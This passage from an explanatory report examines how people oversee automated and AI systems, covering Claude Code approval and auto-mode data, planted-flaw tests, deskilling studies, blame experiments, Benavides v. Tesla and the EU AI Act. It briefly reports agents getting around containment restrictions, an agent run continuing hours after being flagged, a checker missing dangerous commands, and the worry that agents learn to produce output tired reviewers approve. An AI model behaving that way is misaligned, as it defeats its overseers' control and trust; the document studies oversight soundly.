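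With six systems and five conditions, we can't tell how much each condition matters, especially since the systems also differ in other ways, such as sensor quality and operator training. The list is most useful for finding weaknesses before a machine goes into service. A designer could ask, for example, what a controller will see when the machine takes over, or how long an operator needs to recognise that the machine is wrong.

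### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose that in nine out of ten accidents the crew did not understand what the automation was doing. This would not show that confusion caused the accidents if crews on nine out of ten safe flights were equally confused. Accident reports alone can't show how often crews on safe flights are confused.

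Successes are hard to verify because a rescue leaves no wreckage to investigate, and the organisations that count rescues often built or bought the system. Auto GCAS has a strong record, but a fair comparison would also need the hours flown, the crashes it failed to prevent and its unnecessary interventions. Counts are even less certain for machines that act earlier to prevent trouble, because nobody knows whether the trouble would have happened.

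Hindsight also makes the right action look more obvious than it was. We now know the Tupolev's crew should have climbed, but at the time they had an urgent order to descend from a controller who normally sees all the traffic, and he repeated it within seconds. Their manual gave them good reason to trust him. He also told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. Following his order would have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level.

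Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems. The European radar study included TCAS commands that pilots followed as well as those they ignored, and few of the encounters came close to disaster. It showed that pilots often disobeyed a rule introduced after a collision that killed 71 people. Without the study, investigators might have discovered this only after another collision.

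## Daily work with AI: approval records, skills and interviews

Radar records show how pilots respond to collision commands on ordinary flights. Similar records now exist for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. The most detailed cover programmers working with Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch this off, and they could interrupt the agent at any time.

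### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. The share was over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one unbroken stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

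Users may be approving more actions automatically because they have grown tired of checking, or because they have sensibly changed how they supervise the agent. Reading one command at a time reveals little about whether a whole change to a program will work, and programmers can test the result and often undo it. Watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong may catch more mistakes for the same effort. Anthropic favours the second explanation because experienced users also interrupt more.

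The interruption figures only partly support this claim. Someone who approves each action can refuse it, so they have little reason to interrupt. Interruptions should therefore rise as automatic approval spreads. Suppose users interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when the agent runs freely. If the share of free-running turns rises from 20 to 40 per cent, interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent even if no one becomes more watchful. The records are good evidence that people still step in after they stop approving each action, but weak evidence that experience makes them better supervisors.

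Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. The experienced users are also unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

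The agent can also involve the user by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful when the agent detects its own uncertainty but, as with learning to defer, they don't alert the user to mistakes that the agent fails to detect.

### What people catch when they approve each step

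Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. The high approval rate for individual actions doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests were probably harmless.

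To find out what people miss, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic checker, the basis of "auto mode", blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

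The published figures also reveal how far the testers and the checker overlapped.

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the checker and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, so human approval added very little to the checker. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the checker's.

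Anthropic produced these results itself, and it benefits commercially if customers let its agents work for longer. The testers had no code of their own at risk and may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in this test, which matters because a checker that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, so differences in tasks or users could explain the gap.

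Even with these doubts, the test is a strong argument against approving every step. Suppose a programmer has ten minutes to check a task with 100 actions. Approving every action leaves six seconds for each. If the agent presents a plan first and a checker picks out six risky actions, the programmer can spend four minutes on the plan and a minute on each of the six. Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, and says regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. This approach depends on the checker picking the right six actions. In the test, the checker let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

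Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The agent acts, the checker can block it, and the user can interrupt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval if it can't make progress. The user then regains control at a difficult moment, much as the railway signallers did when a platform closed, and may struggle to judge what to do if they have not followed the work.

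### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such difficulties come from how companies design and deploy agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than a person can read them. Users have to judge whether each step is accurate and safe while doing their own work, so they take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to check it, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents.

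Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the next version of the agent may produce more output of that kind. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and do not measure it in any product.

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues think routine approval works badly, but they differ on what should replace it. Anthropic's experienced users watch and intervene, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that people lose track of a process they watch passively. Their remedies include having users record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related changes together, and regularly work without AI. They also want employers to schedule breaks and to have agents checked by people who don't benefit when the work is approved.

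One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission partway through a plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but reply that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead. Both replies are reasonable. The fall in refusals from 17 to 5 per cent within a session is good evidence of the tiredness they describe, but a break might be enough to reverse it. Lasting loss of skill is a separate claim and needs evidence from people working without the AI.

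### Planted flaws as a measure of oversight

An organisation can't tell from ordinary records whether its reviewers are paying attention. If they override 3 per cent of an AI's proposals, the AI may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies report a figure of this kind to governments. The paper is about the transfer of AI research from a company's staff to its own agents. Each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model internally, and report how often the people responsible override deliberately flawed proposals from agents. There are precedents in other fields, such as US airport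 security, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

This would be much more informative than an overall override rate, but a company should also report how often the same people reject sound proposals. Otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A small number of tests would also give an imprecise result. If managers override eight of ten flawed proposals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, and a company may make too few major decisions in a year to narrow it. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the score would probably be too high. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could also use such records to judge staff performance, which would make the tests a form of workplace surveillance.

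Approval does not protect against an AI that acts outside its authority. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents with strong cyber capabilities have already got around restrictions meant to contain them. They want companies to disclose every case in which an agent makes a decision reserved for people.

They also propose measuring how long people take to deal with a problem after an agent causes it. The power to stop an agent is much less useful if people take hours to use it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

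### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

The best-known evidence on lasting loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can point out possible polyps on the screen, but the doctor moves the camera and decides what to remove, so the AI provides decision support.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the first study of how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Zhou (2025) describes the design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months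 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate, 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

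The two groups of patients differed in ways that could affect the result. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised detection. Other differences could have lowered it, and Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes or longer trends could explain some of the fall. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried on days without AI, they would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined.

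Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that trials overstate the benefit of AI, because some doctors who have got used to it may do worse without it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. Zhou considers it hard to argue that these trials overstated the benefit without checking whether the doctors in each one had used AI before.

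A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
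|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their starting rate once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. These doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

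For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a fall that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group. Both results could still be right, because the Polish interval reaches 0.89 and the two teams counted different things. The Polish doctors also still had AI on some days and may have become less attentive on the others, while the Norwegians knew they had to work without it.

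Together, the two studies make a large, general loss of skill from this kind of AI less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. They provide little evidence about machines that take over more of the work, because all of these doctors still operated the camera and removed the polyps. In the life-support experiment, the students who showed signs of losing skill were those who had stopped carrying out repairs.

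### When the AI advises, directs or decides

Workers' accounts show how the same complaint about an AI can call for different remedies depending on who has authority. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States about systems they had used for at least three months. Six were doctors whose AI supported their decisions. Five worked in banks where software approved or rejected loans, and five worked under systems that set their schedules, allocated resources or made recommendations that colleagues expected them to follow. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at work, where participants demonstrated the system.

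Such a small sample can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how common they are. Each arrangement also came from a different sector, so some of the differences between them may be due to the setting, such as a hospital or a bank, rather than the arrangement itself.

The doctors wanted help checking the AI against their own judgement. A radiologist wanted a warning when scan quality might limit the AI's performance, or when a case did not resemble its training data. Experienced doctors preferred brief signals and trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from, but the systems gave everyone the same explanation.

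People whose work the AI directed cared more about patterns than about single decisions. A crew member at a multinational chain wondered why one colleague always got the same station, and whether the software was really rewarding speed. Workers also missed the conversations with managers in which they used to ask questions and negotiate exceptions. When someone came to check that staff in the crew member's workplace were following the system, the staff complied for a while and then went back to their own way. A supply chain analyst, however, complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

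Some of these workers were formally free to disagree with the AI. A recruiting director said that the team usually went with the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who chose differently had to explain why. The software had no formal power to choose a candidate, but it had a good deal of influence in practice because following its recommendation required no explanation.

The bank staff had the least control over the decisions they dealt with. They needed reasons they could pass on to customers, and advice on what an applicant could change to get a different answer. One banker said customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and could only offer the other an apology. Others had seen the software reject people whose bankruptcies followed medical problems or natural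 disasters, and had few ways to add that context or change the result.

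## Accountability: who is held responsible when a joint decision goes wrong

The bank staff had to answer to customers for the software's decisions, which they could rarely change. The person who answers for a decision may not have caused it, so it helps to ask separately who caused the outcome, who could have prevented it, whom people blame, and who pays.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a veto, the grid AI switches the substation while the operator is on the phone and injures the repair crew that nobody had entered into the system. The switching and the missing entry together caused the injury. The operator could have prevented it by watching the countdown, a colleague by recording the crew, or a designer by making the AI wait for confirmation that the site was clear. People may blame the operator, who was on duty. The grid company or its insurer will probably pay.

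### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they could control it and foresee its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If so, neither meets these conditions, and it makes little sense to blame the machine.

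One reply is that a company that deploys an unpredictable machine has chosen to take a risk, and we can hold it responsible for that choice, much as we do the owner of an unpredictable dog. This is a good answer to the question of who should pay, but it is less satisfying about blame, because the company may have tested its machine carefully and had good reason to think the risk worth taking.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator was closest to the accident and had a formal duty to prevent it, even if they had little real control.

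Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same accident, because the operator may get the blame even when nobody deserves it. Giving the operator more authority does not always help. It did not help the Patriot crew, who had the formal power to refuse to fire.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for closing the responsibility gap. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. A grid AI that switches lines without regard to repair crews fails this condition, however well it predicts overloads. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and accept that they are responsible for its effects.

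That person need not be the operator. An unconscious F-16 pilot can't control the aircraft, but Auto GCAS could still meet both conditions through the engineers who built it and the officers who chose to use it. A system may meet neither condition even if an operator approves every action. Tracing is hard to apply in large organisations because the necessary understanding may be spread across a dozen people, none of whom has enough of it alone.

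### Measuring the operator's contribution

Engineers have tried to put a number on how much the human contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to ask how much of the uncertainty about the final action remains once we know what the machine recommended. For a system that recommends one of two actions and leaves the choice to a person, the measure is

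Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

X is the operator's choice and Y is the machine's recommendation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a choice between two equally likely actions and 0 for a choice that is certain. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left about the operator's choice once we know the recommendation, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the choice, and 1 if the two are unrelated.

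In an invented example, a good system recommends switching in half of all cases and waiting in the other half, and the operator follows 98 per cent of each kind of recommendation. H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. The operator and the system agree on switching in 49 per cent of cases, agree on waiting in 49 per cent, and disagree in each direction in 1 per cent, so H(X, Y) is 1.14 bits. The operator's contribution is therefore (1.14 − 1) / 1, or about 14 per cent. If the operator overrode 10 per cent of each kind of recommendation, the operator's contribution would be 47 per cent.

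The measure does not depend on whether the operator's choices are good. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 100 per cent, while one who always does the opposite of the system's recommendation scores zero, because the recommendation still determines the choice. An operator who checks every recommendation thoroughly and never finds a mistake also scores zero, although they would have stopped a bad action. The measure therefore describes who causes outcomes on average and provides little information about who could prevent them.

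Douer and Meyer's model also gives approval and veto the same score if the operator makes the same choices under both. They treat the need to press a button as the only real difference between the two. This is reasonable for an operator who has time to respond, but their model leaves out time. They also assume that the operator and the system behave consistently and, in the model's basic form, that the operator is rational and knows how good the system is.

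An average can't show who caused a particular accident. For that, Douer and Meyer describe an older measure equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a party's action made the difference. If a wrong switching action needed the agreement of both the AI and the operator, either could have stopped it alone, so N is 0 and each scores 1. If either could act alone and both chose to, the action would have gone ahead even if one of them had held back, so N is 1 and each scores 1/2. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a high score for the AI doesn't imply a low score for the operator.

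### How much responsibility people take, and how much they feel

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the average measure on 60 students. The students played quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was defective. Defective items were usually longer, but the lengths overlapped. An automatic system also classified each item, showing a red or green signal. Half of the students had a harder version of the task, and all of them worked with two systems, one that was right 69 per cent of the time and one that was right 87 per cent of the time.

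The prediction in the table is the contribution of an ideal inspector who makes the best use of both sources. Students used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how much they felt they had contributed.

| Student's own ability | System | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Lower | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Higher | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
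| Higher | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students with lower ability contributed almost four times as much as they should have when they worked with the stronger system. They would have done better to copy the system every time. In a second experiment, 30 other students contributed nearly the same amount, 43 per cent. When an operator is much worse at a task than the machine, a larger human contribution can mean more mistakes, so an organisation shouldn't simply try to increase it.

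Students' sense of their own contribution closely followed their measured contribution, although it depended more on how good they thought the system was. They rated their contribution by answering questions about how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have managed without it. They also rated whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible" for the task. Students with lower ability who had used the stronger system gave responsibility an average of 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that people can hold someone responsible for work they think the machine mostly did.

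### Blaming the driver or the car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied how people assign blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. Participants (786 in the first study and 382 in the second) read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The main driver was either a human or a machine, and a second driver was supposed to step in after a mistake. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings because they were similar.

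In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. People then blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with no significant difference between human and machine. In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. When both had made a mistake in this way, people blamed the human more than the machine. Human main drivers were rated about 17 points higher on blame than machine main drivers in the first study, and about 13 points higher in the second.

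People seem to judge a machine less harshly when it shares the driving with a human. In the first study, a machine doing the main driving was rated 57 on average when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it behaved identically in both cases. In the second, the rating was 60 with a human backup and 76 when the car was fully autonomous. People did not think the machines less competent, so low expectations don't explain the difference. The effect disappeared in a third study, with 586 participants, which used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

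These results fit Elish's argument, but they don't show that the blame was unfair, since the human in the stories might have been able to stop the car. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested this more directly with 250 participants. In their stories, a car that had driven itself for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to prevent a crash. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, reading or searching on the car's screen, or daydreaming.

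Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to take over, and they rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale. However, their ratings of the driver's ability had no significant effect on how much they blamed the driver. They blamed a driver who was daydreaming about as much as one who had chosen to read. Overall, they held the driver more responsible than the car by 65 points and more responsible than the manufacturer by 56 points.

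Participants may have reasoned that the driver had accepted a duty to stay alert and broken it. This is the usual reason for blaming a distracted driver, and it is fair if people can keep such a duty. The ethical analysis *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that such blame is legitimate only as long as we can expect the person to foresee the danger and prevent it. The driving experiments suggest that many people can't stay attentive for long while a car drives itself, so the designers who impose this duty should know that drivers will often fail to keep it.

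*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers in both easy and difficult situations. A company could therefore face less blame for the same failure if it kept a human in the car, even one who was unlikely to help.

### When the AI saw what the doctor missed

In medicine, the AI's output is often recorded, so a court can compare it with the doctor's opinion. Researchers led by Michael Bernstein tested how this affects potential jurors. They gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, who had missed bleeding in the brain in one and a sign of lung cancer in the other (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). They varied what people learned about the AI. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) and Medicine@Brown (2025)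 reported the following results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had been right, but when the AI was also wrong, they were not more lenient to a statistically significant degree unless they learned how often it missed things. The lung cancer case showed a similar pattern, with 79 per cent siding with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and about 65 per cent when it had not. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that giving participants the AI's error rates also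 softened their judgements of radiologists who had disagreed with it.

The error rates matter because jurors see only the cases that ended badly. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists dismissed 1,800 of the 1,886 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. If one of those women later developed cancer and sued, the jury would see that a doctor had dismissed a correct warning, but might never hear that most such warnings were false.

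This gives radiologists a reason to act on warnings they don't believe. If fear of lawsuits raised the share of women recalled after an AI-only warning from 4.6 per cent to a hypothetical 20 per cent, the trial would have had 291 more recalls. These would have made radiologists safer from blame. Some might have revealed cancers, but most would probably have led to unnecessary tests.

Treatment decisions create a similar incentive. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked participants to consider a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. The 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians in the analysis rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably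 careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Rearranging the American ratings by the dose the patient received makes the AI's influence easier to see.

| Dose the patient received | The AI recommended this dose | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose, whichever dose the doctor chose, even though the patient was harmed every time. The effect is modest, about a quarter of the typical spread between participants, and all four averages are on the favourable side of the scale. German physicians, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it (5.31 against 6.03). The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase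 Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which reports the same test on 2,000 US adults.

Tacconelli and colleagues see this as reassuring, because legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from using AI. But it also means that a doctor who rejects bad AI advice gets no reward if the patient does well and may face more blame if the patient doesn't. The fear of blame discourages doctors from using their own judgement when the AI is wrong, which is when that judgement is most valuable. The participants rated short stories without hearing lawyers or experts argue the case, so the effect in a real court could be larger or smaller.

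A hospital's procedures can also affect whether jurors blame the clinician. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up study in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The share of jurors who sided with the patient was about 22 percentage points lower when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

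Looking twice may be a sign of care, but this radiologist missed the bleed both times. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not make people more accurate overall. Adopting the procedure could reduce a hospital's legal risk without making its patients safer. Nobody yet knows whether a second look would also reduce liability when the AI misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

### Benavides v. Tesla

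In August 2025, a jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and a car manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's partly automated driving system, switched on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending to look for it. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

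The federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the responsibility, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death in a lawsuit tied directly to Autopilot.

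The main question in the case was who could have prevented the crash. McGee could have, by watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have too, by blocking Autopilot on roads like this one, using a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or making the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also said that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was, as Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. If Tesla did mislead him, McGee lacked the understanding that tracing requires.

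Tesla's supporters reply that McGee had taken control. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), a brief by business groups, says that he was pressing the accelerator and so overriding the car's safety features. It adds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that automatic braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop for dangers that don't exist. The concern about false braking is serious, as the Uber case also showed, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about driver monitoring, because a camera that checks where the driver is looking doesn't have to brake the car.

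In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which had not ruled by autumn 2026. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap would reduce the total to about $170 million. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) objects to any punitive award when the jury found the driver mainly responsible.

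That objection wrongly assumes that more blame for the driver means less for the company. A driver can be reckless while the manufacturer is also at fault for a design that makes recklessness more likely or more dangerous. As in the experiments, the jury put most of the blame on the human, but the verdict was still very expensive for the company. Awad and colleagues had worried that juries would let manufacturers off lightly, and one verdict, especially one under appeal, can't show that they were wrong.

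### When the maker accepts liability

Some companies have offered to take responsibility. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. The philosophy article *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* contrasts two companies' responses to crashes in 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus, while Tesla, after a fatal Autopilot crash, stressed that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility". Beckers and colleagues report that makers of partly automated cars generally put liability on the driver through their terms of use.

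Who pays for crashes affects which safety features manufacturers install. Suppose a driver-monitoring camera costs $100 per car and prevents crashes that would cost an average of $200 per car (both figures are invented). A manufacturer that pays all crash costs would save $200 per car, so it has a financial reason to fit the camera, but one that pays only a third would save about $67 and has no such reason. This example leaves out punitive damages and the effect of crashes on sales, both of which would strengthen the case for the camera.

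The argument for making the company pay all the costs is strongest when the machine has full control and the person has nothing to do. If safety also depends on the driver's attention, a driver who will never have to pay has somewhat less reason to be careful, although fear of injury remains. In that case, it makes more sense to divide the costs between the company and the driver.

The value of the promise also depends on when the machine stops being in charge. If a car alerts the driver to take over only two seconds before a crash, a company whose liability ended with the alert would pay nothing, and the driver would be in the position that Beckers and colleagues described. The promise is worth little unless it covers the time a person reasonably needs to understand the situation and respond.

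A small software company that promised to pay for a blackout could go bankrupt before covering even a small part of the cost, so a buyer would need to see insurance. Injured people can also be paid without learning what went wrong or why anyone thought the system was safe. A company that settles every claim quietly may be less accountable than one that contests a claim and has to show its internal records to a jury.

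### What a signature preserves

Many organisations respond to these problems by requiring a person to sign off on each decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that governments risk mistaking a human's presence for human judgement. In Spatola's research, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Checking only whether a person reviewed the decision would not reveal this.

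A signature has some value because it gives an injured person someone to question and the organisation someone who must be able to explain the decision. The bank's customers would have been better off if the person they spoke to had known the reasons for a refusal and been able to reopen the case.

But if the person who signs lacks the information, time or freedom to refuse, the signature only makes them look accountable. It may even make matters worse, because people seem to blame the human with little regard for how little they could do, and to blame the machine less because a human was there. The Tempe operator had full authority to brake, but Uber had designed a job in which someone was likely to stop watching.

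One improvement would be to record, along with the name of the person who signs each approval, what they saw, how long they had and whether they had independent evidence. Organisations could run tests with planted errors under the same conditions. The manager who sets those conditions should also sign for them. If a manager gives an operator six seconds to approve each action, and the operator approves a dangerous one, the manager should have to explain why six seconds seemed enough.

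## What laws and safety regulators require

The law can divide authority between people and machines in several ways, including by requiring a signature. Some rules reserve the decision for a person, so a grid operator might have to choose every switching action. Others let the machine act but require someone who can step in, so the operator might only need to be able to stop the AI's switching. A few let the machine decide alone within limits, so the operator might leave certain switches to the AI overnight.

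### The EU AI Act: someone who can intervene

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Many of its duties apply only to "high-risk" AI, which includes software for screening job applicants, scoring credit and keeping critical infrastructure safe. The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that develop or sell the AI) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A person does not have to approve each output, so both approval and veto arrangements can comply.

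Oversight has to suit the system's risks, independence and setting. The design must enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a grid AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies | Know that it can't detect repair crews that nobody has entered |
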